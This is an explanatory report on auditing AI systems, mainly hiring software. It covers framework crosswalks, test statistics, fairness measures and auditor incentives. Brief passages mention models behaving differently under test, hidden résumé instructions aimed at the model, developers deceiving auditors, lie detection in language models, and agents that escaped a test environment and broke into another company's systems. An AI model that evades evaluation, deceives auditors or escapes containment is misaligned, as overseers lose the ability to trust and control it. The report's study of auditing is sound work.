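| Thresholds | Every criterion in the chosen categories; no impact ratio | None; the organisation usually sets its own tolerance | All of clauses 4 to 10; the organisation sets its own risk criteria | Required steps; no metric or limit |
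| Who may assess | Licensed CPAs | Anyone | Certification bodies, preferably accredited | Anyone |
| Output | Report with an opinion | Nothing official | Certificate | Bias profile, which the organisation writes |
| Validity period | No expiry date; a Type 2 report covers a stated past period | None | Normally three years, with yearly surveillance | None; the organisation updates the profile |
| Public visibility | Restricted, with an optional public summary (SOC 3) | Up to the organisation | Anyone may see the certificate, but it omits the detailed findings | Up to the organisation |

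### How crosswalks work

Companies that work with several of these documents often use a crosswalk, a table that maps the provisions of one framework to those of another. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* page includes a Microsoft-supplied crosswalk from the AI RMF to ISO/IEC 42001. NIST staff review submissions before posting them, but NIST warns that a listing does not imply endorsement or mean that either document covers everything in the other.

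Microsoft's crosswalk on NIST's site lists the related provisions of ISO/IEC 42001 beside each subcategory of the framework. Many of these provisions are from Annex B, whose numbering matches that of the controls in Annex A. Microsoft worked from the final draft of the standard, and some names are inconsistent. B.2.2, for example, is labeled "AI policy" in several rows and "Customers" in another.

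A row in a crosswalk means only that the provisions in it are related. *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan, 2024), which sets out NIST's approach to mapping security and privacy documents, points out that many mappings leave users to guess whether two provisions are equivalent, whether they overlap, or whether one helps to achieve the other. Such a crosswalk saves readers a little time by directing them to relevant passages, but they still have to read both documents.

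Scarfone and colleagues also describe more informative kinds of mapping. In a supportive mapping, the mapper can record that one provision is an optional way of achieving another, an essential part of it, or a step that must come before it. In a set theory mapping, the mapper records whether one provision contains, equals or partly overlaps another, and whether the comparison concerns their wording, meaning or results. Secure Controls Framework's *NIST IR 8477-Based Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* (2026) uses this method to compare ISO/IEC 42001 with its own catalogue of controls. It marks some parts of the standard, such as the clause on scope, as having no counterpart.

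This extra information would be useful for the impact ratio. Microsoft matched Measure 2.11, the NIST subcategory on evaluating fairness and bias, to only two provisions, B.5.4 and B.5.5, which concern impacts on individuals and society. A company could write a thoughtful impact assessment that identifies bias as a danger without ever calculating a selection rate. It would then have some evidence for B.5.4 but very little for Measure 2.11. A bias test fits more obviously under B.6.2.4, on verification and validation, which Microsoft matched to several other Measure subcategories but not to this one.

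Crosswalks between larger units help even less. One for ISO/IEC 42005, the guidance on impact assessment, maps only whole categories (NIST, 2025). Govern 1 has seven subcategories, ranging from legal requirements to shutting systems down safely, and the crosswalk matches them all to the same three clauses.

### Following one provision across the documents

Suppose the vendor's test data contain 1,000 résumés, of which 30 come from applicants who disclosed a disability. The closest match in the NIST framework is Map 2.3, under which an organisation identifies and documents issues with its data, including representativeness. A memo noting that 30 is a small number would largely meet the part on representativeness.

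Microsoft matched Map 2.3 to eight provisions of ISO/IEC 42001, including B.7.4 on data quality. A vendor that has adopted the corresponding control, A.7.4, must set requirements for its data and meet them, so a memo is not enough. The auditor could record a nonconformity if the vendor's rule was to test at least 100 résumés from each group, but the same data would pass if the rule was 20. An assessor using IEEE 7003 would have to judge whether 30 is enough. SOC 2 has no real equivalent. An accountant examining processing integrity might confirm that all 1,000 résumés reached the software intact, and someone mapping the standards loosely could count that as data quality too.

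Suppose a compliance manager enters "representative data" in a spreadsheet as a single control, attaches the memo and marks the control complete for all four documents. Anyone reading the spreadsheet would wrongly conclude that the vendor had met four equivalent requirements. The vendor has recorded a concern, which may satisfy NIST's wording, but it has not shown that its data meet any requirement or that 30 résumés are enough. The memo is also barely relevant to SOC 2.

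The risk grows when people chain crosswalks, for example by connecting NIST to SOC 2 through ISO/IEC 42001. Scarfone and colleagues warn against assuming that each link in the chain means the same thing.

In *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, Dhiman (2026) compares the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 with the EU's AI Act and calls the crosswalks in common use "incomplete and, in places, misleading". According to Dhiman, they obscure differences in legal force, what each document governs and how it treats risk. A vendor relying on such a crosswalk might think its ISO certificate showed compliance with a law that the certification body had never assessed it against.

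### Complementary layers or costly overlap

Some people see the documents as complementary layers. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) proposes a scheme in which regulation sets a legal minimum, standards turn it into specifications, and certification provides an independent check. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser takes a similar view of ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1, a private scheme for AI agents. He advises buyers to check for both because ISO/IEC 42001 covers the management system and AIUC-1 covers the agent.

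The hiring example gives this view some support. If a SOC 2 accountant has tested processing integrity, an employer has more reason to trust the log staff use to calculate the impact ratio. Managers who see the ratio at an ISO/IEC 42001 review could then have staff follow IEEE 7003 to look for the cause. But none of the four documents sets a minimum ratio, so the layered scheme relies on the law for that.

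Others think the number of schemes is a problem. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025), a report funded by Google.org, says that companies are unsure which frameworks to follow and which firms to hire to check them. It cites a dataset of more than 1,400 AI-related standards. Dhiman describes companies that handle certification, risk management and legal compliance separately, with a separate inventory of AI systems, risk register and set of monitoring reports for each.

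Three assessors could easily ask the hiring vendor for records of the same model update in three formats. Dhiman recommends keeping a single library of controls and evidence, which should save staff a good deal of time. It would probably save less on audit fees, because each assessor still has to judge the evidence against different criteria.

There is little evidence on how large these costs are. Dhiman worked mainly from documents and acknowledges that the proposed way of combining the frameworks still needs field studies. Many of the 1,400 standards would be irrelevant to any one company, so the total does not show how many audits a typical vendor goes through. No survey seems to have measured how often AI vendors pay for overlapping audits, or whether buyers can tell the documents apart. Researchers could study the question about buyers cheaply by showing purchasing staff the vendor's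 SOC 2 report and ISO certificate, then asking whether anyone had checked the software for bias.

A more serious worry is that vendors will choose whichever scheme is easiest for them. Faveri and colleagues raise this concern about companies that operate across borders and can seek out lenient rules. A vendor with a ratio of 0.70 has a reason to buy a SOC 2 report and an ISO certificate and avoid any assessment with a fixed minimum. It could then truthfully advertise two independent audits, and some employers would assume that at least one covered bias.

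Merging the schemes would not entirely prevent this, because vendors also make choices within a scheme. Supkis Cheek of Caseware told Journal of Accountancy that a vendor must consider its own AI risks before an examination, and that this assessment later helps determine the criteria. She calls this "scope negotiation". Zeltser notes that vendors choose their own scope and auditor under AIUC-1, as they do under SOC 2.

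Faveri and colleagues also describe a dilemma for anyone writing new rules. Distinct rules may improve on the old ones but make the overall system more complicated, while copying existing rules keeps it simpler but entrenches them. For hiring software, merging the four documents would simplify the system but still leave vendors to set their own limits. A fifth scheme that required vendors to publish their impact ratios would add complexity, but it would give employers and applicants a figure they cannot reliably get from the other four.

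## Why testing AI behaviour is harder than testing security controls

In a SOC 2 examination, an auditor can tell from dated records whether a company disabled a former employee's account on time, and another competent auditor would reach the same conclusion. Some claims about AI are almost as easy to check. If the hiring vendor's log covers every applicant from January to June, an auditor can recompute the impact ratio for those months.

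Testing becomes difficult when a claim goes beyond the log, such as a claim about how the software will treat next year's applicants or how often it invents qualifications. Auditors have few settled methods for testing such claims. Consistent practices for making AI evaluations valid and reproducible "are only beginning to emerge", according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026).

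### Outputs that vary between runs

Suppose the vendor rebuilds its software around a large language model, which reads each résumé and recommends whether to advance the applicant. Such models usually select words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness. Setting the temperature to zero should remove it, but *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that GPT-4o mini still produced distinct outputs in about 24% of repeated runs and Llama 3.1 8B in about 9%. These are small, older models, and two differently worded answers may still lead to the same decision.

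Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, looked at success and failure instead of wording. They ran 15 models as agents on two sets of tasks, one for general assistants and one for customer service, and repeated each task five times. If an agent succeeds at a task in a proportion *s* of its runs, its consistency score is:

(2*s* − 1)²

An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1 for outcome consistency, one that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36. All 15 models, including those from mid-2026, had low outcome consistency, and many also did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions.

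An auditor who runs each test once would miss this variation. Even five runs may not reveal it. If the hiring software advances a particular résumé 80% of the time, there is about a one in three chance that five runs will all agree:

0.8⁵ + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.33

The variation also makes records harder to check. If the auditor reruns a résumé and gets a different decision from the one in the log, the log may be wrong, or the software may have produced a different result the second time.

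Random variation affects the impact ratio less, because it largely averages out across a group. With 1,000 applicants in each group, independent variation between runs would give each group's selection rate a standard deviation of at most about 1.6 percentage points. The vendor could therefore make a fairly precise claim about its impact ratio even if it could not promise any applicant the same decision twice.

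Auditors also have to say what they are counting. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives an example from Anthropic's report on its Claude 2 model. Anthropic collected five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts had produced a response worse than a standard refusal. Readers can calculate the failure rate per prompt, but not the rate per response, which matters more to users.

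### An open-ended range of inputs

Nobody can list every résumé the software might receive. Applicants use different layouts and languages, and some may hide text in a résumé that instructs the model to advance them. An auditor therefore has to generalise from a sample without a complete list to draw it from.

NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes benchmark accuracy, a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions, from generalised accuracy, its expected accuracy across the wider range of similar questions. People often confuse the two. Generalised accuracy is more uncertain because the evaluator might have happened to pick easy questions. NIST found that two models could differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy.

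Suppose the auditor somehow manages to draw 900 résumés at random from all those the software will process. A failure means that the software credits an applicant with a qualification that is not on the résumé, and the auditor finds none. The same method as for the 25 leavers in the SOC 2 example, but with 95% confidence, gives the upper bound on the failure rate *f*:

(1 − *f*)^900 = 0.05

*f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/900) ≈ 0.0033

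The auditor can be 95% confident that the failure rate is no more than about 0.33%, which would still allow some 3,300 failures per million résumés. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends that surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication estimate this limit by dividing 3 by the number of cases. For 900 cases, that also gives about 0.33%.

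Whether 0.33% is good enough depends on the harm a failure could cause. An employer might tolerate an occasional invented typing certificate, but not an invented medical licence. If the true failure rate were one in 1,000, 900 tests would have a 41% chance of finding no failures. Kaur calculates that reducing that chance to 5% takes about 3,000 tests, or about 30,000 if the failure rate is one in 10,000.

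These figures assume that the tests are independent. Testers often write a few templates and paraphrase them, and a model that handles one version will probably handle the others. Suppose the 900 résumés were really 36 originals in 25 versions each, with a correlation of 0.1 between results for versions of the same original. A standard correction gives the effective number of tests:

900 ÷ (1 + (25 − 1) × 0.1) ≈ 265

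The upper bound would more than triple, to roughly 1.1%. Kaur warns that this correction is approximate, but clustering always makes a clean result less informative.

### Hand-picked and adversarial tests

The 0.33% bound also requires the tests to represent real use. Suppose the testers pick 900 single-column résumés, and the software invents a qualification whenever a résumé has two columns. If 10% of real applicants use two columns, the software will fail on 10% of real résumés despite passing every test. More single-column tests would not reveal the problem. Models can also behave differently when someone is testing them, so even realistic inputs may give misleading results.

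Kaur compared the prompts in two popular safety benchmarks with 9,089 real requests to chatbots. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real requests. The designers may have intended this, since the prompts imitate attempts to misuse a model, but it makes the benchmarks a poor basis for estimating failure rates in ordinary use.

In adversarial testing, or red-teaming, testers try to make a system fail. Software that survives difficult attacks may still fail on easier cases, because testers could spend weeks on hidden instructions and never try a résumé with two columns. They also tend to adapt each attack to the system's last response, so Kaur counts a whole campaign by one expert as a single trial, even if it includes a hundred prompts.

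A failed attack can still be strong probabilistic evidence that a system is acceptable. Suppose a team of experts would break 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones. It would fail against 10% of unsafe systems and 90% of acceptable ones, so a failure should multiply the auditor's odds that the system is acceptable by nine. But the auditor needs to know the team's success rates, which requires trying its methods on systems with known weaknesses. Kaur says AI laboratories routinely build such systems but almost never report the results.

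A count of tests is therefore not very informative by itself. In August 2026, KPMG (2026) announced that aIQ Capture, an AI agent platform it had developed, had earned certification under AIUC-1, the private scheme for AI agents. Testers ran "more than 900 technical tests" on the platform, including tests for hallucinations (false output), high-risk topics, content safety and prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into the model's input. KPMG's announcement does not state how many tests the platform failed, how many tests covered each risk, or how the testers chose the tests.

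If the testers had divided 900 tests equally among five kinds of risk and found no failures, each kind would have had 180 tests. The upper bound on the failure rate for each kind would be about 1.7%, or some 16,500 failures per million uses, but only if the tests were random and representative. Some were attacks meant to challenge the agent, so the total does not support any such bound. The testing may still have been worthwhile, particularly if it exposed weaknesses that KPMG then fixed. A buyer should ask what failures occurred and how the tests were selected before relying on the figure of 900.

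### Tests that measure something else

A test can be large, random and repeatable but measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is how well a test measures the property it is supposed to measure. Kaur points out that people use very different tests to support claims that a model is safe. XSTest includes 250 harmless prompts that measure how often a model refuses requests it should accept. SafetyBench tests knowledge with multiple-choice questions, but a model might know which answer is safe and still help a user do something dangerous.

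For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% offered evidence of construct validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The review stops at 2024, so newer benchmarks may be better.

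NAAIMES, an international network of government AI institutes, advises outside evaluators to define what they want to measure before they choose a test. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) also warns that automatic grading can draw evaluators towards whatever a machine can easily score. The hiring vendor, for instance, might claim that its software "identifies the best candidates" and test this by comparing the software's recommendations with recruiters' past decisions. A computer can score that comparison in seconds, but close agreement might only mean that the software has learned the recruiters' prejudices.

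### Fairness measures that conflict

Choosing a test is especially hard for fairness, because common measures can be mathematically incompatible. Four quantities are needed to see why:

- The base rate, *p*, is the share of a group's applicants who are qualified.
- The true positive rate, TPR, is the share of qualified applicants whom the software advances.
- Precision, PPV, is the share of advanced applicants who are qualified.
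- The false positive rate, FPR, is the share of unqualified applicants whom the software advances.

In a group of *N* applicants, the software advances *N* × *p* × TPR qualified people. These make up a share PPV of everyone it advances, so the number of unqualified people it advances is:

*N* × *p* × TPR × (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV

Dividing by the number of unqualified applicants, *N* × (1 − *p*), gives the false positive rate:

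FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

Suppose the software has a precision and a true positive rate of 0.8 for both groups, but 50% of the first group and 30% of the second are qualified. The false positive rates are then:

First group: 0.5/0.5 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.8 = 0.20

Second group: 0.3/0.7 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.086

With 1,000 applicants in each group, the results would be:

| | First group | Second group |
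|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 500 | 300 |
| Qualified applicants advanced | 400 | 240 |
| Unqualified applicants advanced | 100 | 60 |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| Precision | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 8.6% |
| Selection rate | 50% | 30% |

The vendor could truthfully say that qualified people in both groups are equally likely to advance, and that a recommendation is equally reliable for both. A critic could reply, also truthfully, that an unqualified applicant from the first group is more than twice as likely to advance as one from the second. The impact ratio is 0.30 ÷ 0.50 = 0.60, well below the four-fifths threshold.

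The vendor could equalise the false positive rates by advancing 140 unqualified applicants from the second group instead of 60. But precision for that group would fall to 240 ÷ 380, or about 63%, and employers might distrust the software's recommendations. The conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal, if everyone the software advances is qualified, or if it advances no qualified applicants. Real hiring software is unlikely to meet any of these conditions exactly.

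An auditor cannot determine which measure matters most by collecting more data, so the criteria have to specify the metric, the groups to compare, the acceptable difference and how to decide who is qualified. IEEE 7003 leaves the choice of metric to the organisation, so an auditor using it would need to agree on these points before testing starts.

### Models that change between audits

A rule for disabling accounts can stay the same for years, while the hiring vendor may update its model every month. The vendor can also change the software's behaviour without changing the model. For example, raising the cut-off from 70 to 75 could sharply lower the impact ratio if many applicants from the second group score between 70 and 75.

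Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, call this problem configuration drift. Their examples include changes to a model's standing instructions, its safety filters, the tools it can use and the databases it searches. They warn that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. Brundage works at AVERI, an institute that promotes independent auditing of AI companies.

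Frequent updates also reduce the evidence available for each version. If an auditor runs 900 tests over six months and the vendor releases a new version each month, each version gets only 150 tests. With no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 2% for each version, compared with 0.33% if all 900 tests had covered a single version. The auditor could combine the results only with evidence that the updates had not affected the relevant behaviour.

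### Dependence on another company's model

Many vendors build their products on a larger company's model. Such a vendor typically has its own logs, its instructions to the model and records of what the product did, according to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026). It does not have the training data or the weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. The hiring vendor therefore could not show these to an auditor. It also might not know whether the training data included the auditor's test résumés, or whether the supplier had changed the model since the last audit.

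SOC 2 lets a vendor carve its server host out of the audit, but carving out a model's supplier works less well when the audit covers behaviour. Even if the supplier tests the model for bias and finds none, the vendor's instructions and cut-off score might introduce some. Someone has to test the finished product, and if they find a problem, the vendor may not be able to identify its cause without the supplier's help.

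### Limited access for auditors

An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs to a system and look at the outputs. White-box access also lets the auditor inspect the model's weights and internal calculations. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) adds "outside-the-box" access, which covers code, documents, data and the company's own test results. External researchers often have only black-box access, while a company's internal teams may see everything, according to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026).

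How much an auditor gains from greater access to a model depends on what the audit is meant to measure. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) simulated audits with different amounts of access, data and computing power. In one experiment, the auditor estimated the gap between two groups in a model's average predictions. More queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the auditor had enough computing power to learn from them. Access to the model's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

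In another experiment, the developer sometimes cheated by reporting the model's answer to a different input. An auditor who saw only yes-or-no answers did no better than chance at detecting this, regardless of the number of queries. When the auditor could see the model's raw scores and internal layers, average detection performance rose to roughly 0.7, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection. These experiments used small, artificial models with five inputs, so the exact figures would not apply to commercial software. But the contrast makes sense, and it suggests that an auditor could measure the hiring software's impact ratio without seeing its internals, as long as the answers came from the product on sale.

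Auditors may struggle to get basic access. Goyal and colleagues describe an investigation after autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three outside researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices to answer seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

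### Narrower claims and fresher evidence

The simplest remedy is for the vendor to narrow its claim about the impact ratio, for example to version 4.2 of the software, a cut-off score of 70 and applicants for warehouse jobs. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* applies the same idea to image recognition, where a company might claim that adding a specified amount of noise to the images won't reduce its system's accuracy below a stated level.

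Accountants already sell work of this kind. Sensiba's *AI Accuracy* describes agreed-upon procedures that can include recalculating accuracy figures for a sample of cases. But the client decides what to test, so it can choose tests that make its system look good.

The vendor could also keep the same version between audits and record the model, instructions and settings behind each result. The audit would then stay relevant for longer, but the vendor would have to delay improvements, including security fixes, or accept that the audit no longer covered the version on sale.

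Continuous testing avoids that choice. The vendor could rerun a set of tests before each release and calculate the impact ratio from live results every week. NIST staff wrote in March 2026 of a growing need to monitor AI systems in real-world settings. Brundage and colleagues suggest examining slow-changing matters such as governance once or twice a year, reviewing major releases as they happen, and monitoring fast-changing behaviour automatically. Under their proposal, a certificate would lapse or drop to a lower status if its conditions were no longer met. They say there is no consensus yet on how large a change should trigger a new assessment. Because a company that sees the same tests repeatedly could train its model to pass them, Brundage and colleagues also want companies to promise not to train on test material without the auditor's consent.

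Deeper access would help auditors detect deception, but companies worry about trade secrets and users' privacy. Auditors could work on the company's premises or in a secure computing environment where they can test the model without copying it. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried such an environment, though only with small systems not in commercial use.

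More access is not always enough. Goyal and colleagues trained detectors to recognise lies by language models. With full access and the most data, the detectors averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on, but only 0.67 on other kinds. For some kinds of lie, extra access made the results worse. An auditor who reports that a detector found no lies should therefore state which kinds of lie it was trained on.

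### AVERI's levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of companies that develop the most capable AI. The level indicates how confident the auditor is in a conclusion, so an audit at a high AAL could still find that a company's safeguards are very poor.

| Level | Typical work | What it could detect | What it could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
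| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months of testing one system, mostly from outside | Obvious failures in safeguards; dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months of work with partial access to internals, extensive documents and staff interviews | Negligence; selective reporting of good results | Undisclosed systems; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
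| AAL-3, high | Several years with full access and continuous monitoring | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Extremely sophisticated deception; compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks by several teams, including hardware tests and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, even on a small scale | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

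The proposal recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for the most capable AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by the middle of the year with enough investment. They thought the two highest levels might be possible in 2027 but were very unsure. The cost figures are loose estimates, and two of the many co-authors work for the company behind AIUC-1, which sells certification and would benefit from greater demand for audits.

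At AAL-1, auditors take most of the company's statements on trust, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the work would not count as an audit under some standards in other fields. At AAL-2, auditors would check that the model they tested is the one customers use.

Few hiring vendors would pay $300,000 for an audit, and the proposal's four risk categories do not single out bias. But an auditor of hiring software could copy the proposal's practice of stating what an audit might have missed. For example, the auditor could report an impact ratio of 0.70 for version 4.2 after three weeks of black-box testing, and add that they had only the vendor's word that this was the version on sale.

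## Who checks the auditors

In SOC 2, ISO/IEC 42001 and most private AI audits, the company under audit chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor known for reporting problems may therefore lose work to a more lenient one. An auditor who wants to keep the hiring vendor as a client can be lenient without lying, by accepting the vendor's reasons for leaving out the 150 incomplete applications. Leaving them out raises the impact ratio to 0.82.

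Suppose the audit fee is $20,000 a year, and the auditor expects four more years of work if the vendor is happy. That puts $80,000 at stake. Call this amount *R*, the chance that someone catches a lenient audit *p*, and the auditor's loss if caught *L*. An auditor who cared only about money would do an honest audit only if:

*p* × *L* > *R*

If the chance of getting caught is 5%, the loss would have to exceed $1.6 million. Most auditors presumably have other reasons to be honest, but the formula helps explain the possible remedies. Licensing and liability increase *L*, because a dishonest auditor can lose a licence or a lawsuit. Inspection increases *p*. Independence rules reduce *R* by stopping auditors from selling consulting work to the clients they audit, which may be worth more than the audit. Accreditation bodies can catch poor work and withdraw their approval, so they increase both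 *p* and *L*. Random assignment and payment from a common pool reduce *R* the most, because the client can no longer reward a lenient auditor.

### Evidence from other industries

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reviews studies of these incentives in other fields. Car owners who can choose their inspector tend to choose a lenient one. Emissions testing stations with more opportunities to sell other services were more likely to pass cars that exceeded the limits. In nearly 17,000 supplier audits, inspectors were more lenient with companies they had inspected before.

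The evidence is mixed. One study found that the prospect of selling other services could lower the quality of statutory audits, but not of independent expert reports on takeover targets. Studies of rotation, in which a client has to change auditors periodically, have also had mixed results. A new auditor may notice things the old one missed, but needs time to learn the client's business.

The best-known audit failure is Enron, which overstated its profits by $1.5 billion while paying Arthur Andersen for both auditing and consulting. In 2002 the US Congress responded with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which restricted the other services auditors of public companies could sell to their clients and required lead audit partners to rotate. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to oversee those auditors. According to a study cited by Raji and colleagues, auditors subject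 to PCAOB inspection did better work than auditors the board was not allowed to inspect. The second group mostly audited foreign companies, so inspection may not explain the whole difference.

The PCAOB has no authority over SOC 2 audits. The table compares the remedies that apply to SOC 2 auditors, accredited ISO certifiers and AI auditors outside both systems.

| Remedy | Accounting firms (SOC 2) | Accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers | Unregulated AI auditors |
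|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | State licence | None, but auditors must meet minimum qualifications | None |
| Independence rules | Professional ethics code | No consulting on AI management for clients they certify | Whatever the auditor adopts or the contract requires |
| Accreditation | None; licensing has a similar role | Yes | None |
| Inspection | Peer review every three years | Assessment by the accreditation body | None |
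| Liability | Lawsuits and loss of licence | Lawsuits and loss of accreditation | Lawsuits |
| Random assignment | No | No | No |
| Pooled payment | No | No | No |

A certifier without accreditation belongs in the last column, even if its certificates look official. Private schemes can add their own rules, but the companies that run them, such as the one behind AIUC-1, may also have conflicts of interest.

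### The Gujarat trial

The strongest evidence for assigning auditors at random and paying them from a common pool comes from a field experiment on industrial pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). From 1996, highly polluting plants there had to send the state regulator a yearly audit by a firm that the plants themselves hired and paid.

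Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements, even though the rules looked strict. Plants reported paying only about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant would have cost about 40,000. Under the rules, members of each audit team needed specified science or engineering degrees, and the team had to be recertified every two years. No firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

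The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly chose 233 for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, or about $900.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
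- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

To measure honesty under the old system, the researchers also had the colleges repeat readings at some of those plants, without warning the auditors. About 29% of the auditors' readings there falsely showed compliance with the legal limit. The results were worse for particulates, a form of air pollution. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit, but the repeat readings found that 59% did. Auditors also reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, but only 19% of the repeat readings fell in that range. They seem to have invented readings that would pass without looking suspiciously good.

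The new system reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, which left roughly 5% of readings falsely reported as compliant. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come merely from attracting better auditors.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations. Air pollution fell by 0.05 standard deviations and the share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, but both changes were too small to distinguish from chance.

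Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, probably because they were the most likely to face severe penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases when readings exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% when they were under 1.5 times the limit. A few extreme readings also account for part of the average effect, which shrinks to 0.11 standard deviations if the top 1% are capped, though Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

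The researchers tested the four parts as a package, so they could not measure each one's effect. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped, but there was no randomised comparison to confirm it. By a rough estimate, the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300. The trial lasted only two years, and the people repeating the readings might eventually have begun colluding with the auditors.

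### How far the trial carries over to AI

Gujarat's auditors had degrees, certificates and limits on how long they could keep a client, but many still filed false reports while their clients controlled their pay. AI auditors face the same temptation, so there is good reason to doubt that qualifications alone will keep them honest. It is much less certain that the reforms would work as well for AI.

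They would probably work best for claims like the impact ratio. A second auditor could recalculate the ratio from the same log and definitions. If a scheme rechecked a random 20% of audits, an auditor who had shaded ten reports would have an 89% chance of having at least one of them rechecked:

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

Rechecking would be less useful for ISO/IEC 42001 or IEEE 7003, where honest auditors can disagree. A bonus for agreement could encourage them to give conventional answers. Rechecking a test of behaviour would also require the vendor to preserve the version of the system that the first auditor tested.

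Gujarat's regulator could also force plants to accept an assigned auditor. A vendor that disliked its assigned SOC 2 auditor could usually drop SOC 2 and offer customers something else, unless a law or a group of large buyers required it. Even an honest report might change little. Polluting plants risked losing their electricity, but an employer who reads that the ratio is 0.70 may buy the software anyway.

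A flat fee would be harder to set for AI audits, because they range from recalculating one figure to months of testing. Auditors also need time to learn a complicated system. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments might need to last longer than a year where this learning takes a lot of work. Longer assignments would give auditors time to become friendly with the client, but the client still could not dismiss them for an unwelcome finding.

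### Research on AI auditors

Researchers disagree about what makes an auditor a "third party". Raji and colleagues apply the term to ostensibly independent parties engaged specifically to conduct an audit. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) reserves it for people who have no contract with the company. By that definition, an accountant whom a vendor pays for a SOC 2 report is a second party. A buyer who sees "third-party audit" in an advertisement should therefore ask who paid for the audit.

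Raji and colleagues compared 13 audit systems, in fields ranging from organic food to clinical trials. Every system in which companies chose and paid their own third-party auditors had some form of accreditation. All the systems gave auditors access to confidential information, while outsiders investigating AI often had no such access and sometimes faced legal threats. Drawing on experience with the PCAOB, they recommended an audit oversight board, along with a national system for reporting harm from algorithms. The board could require auditor rotation, discipline auditors and stop them from selling other services to the companies they audit.

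Costanza-Chock and colleagues identified 438 people and 189 organisations involved in AI auditing or related work. They interviewed ten leading figures and received 152 survey responses, only 56 of them from people who had taken part in an audit. One interviewee, Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute, said that AI auditing "isn't really a thing at this point". The study recommended mandatory independent audits against clear standards, disclosure of key findings, and a formal system for evaluating auditors. It also recommended telling people when an algorithm makes decisions about them and letting those most likely to be harmed take part in audits, though rejected job applicants are rarely told or included.

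Both papers discuss audits of two hiring-software companies, HireVue and pymetrics. HireVue hired the consultancy ORCAA, whose audit relied on documents and interviews. Critics accused HireVue of misrepresenting the results, and anyone who wanted to read the report had to sign a confidentiality agreement. Pymetrics let outside researchers examine its code and test it on deliberately biased data, and they published their methods and results. But pymetrics paid for the audit and helped frame its questions, and some of its employees co-wrote the published paper. The pymetrics audit was therefore much more open than HireVue's but hardly more independent, though publication did at least let other researchers see these problems and object to them.

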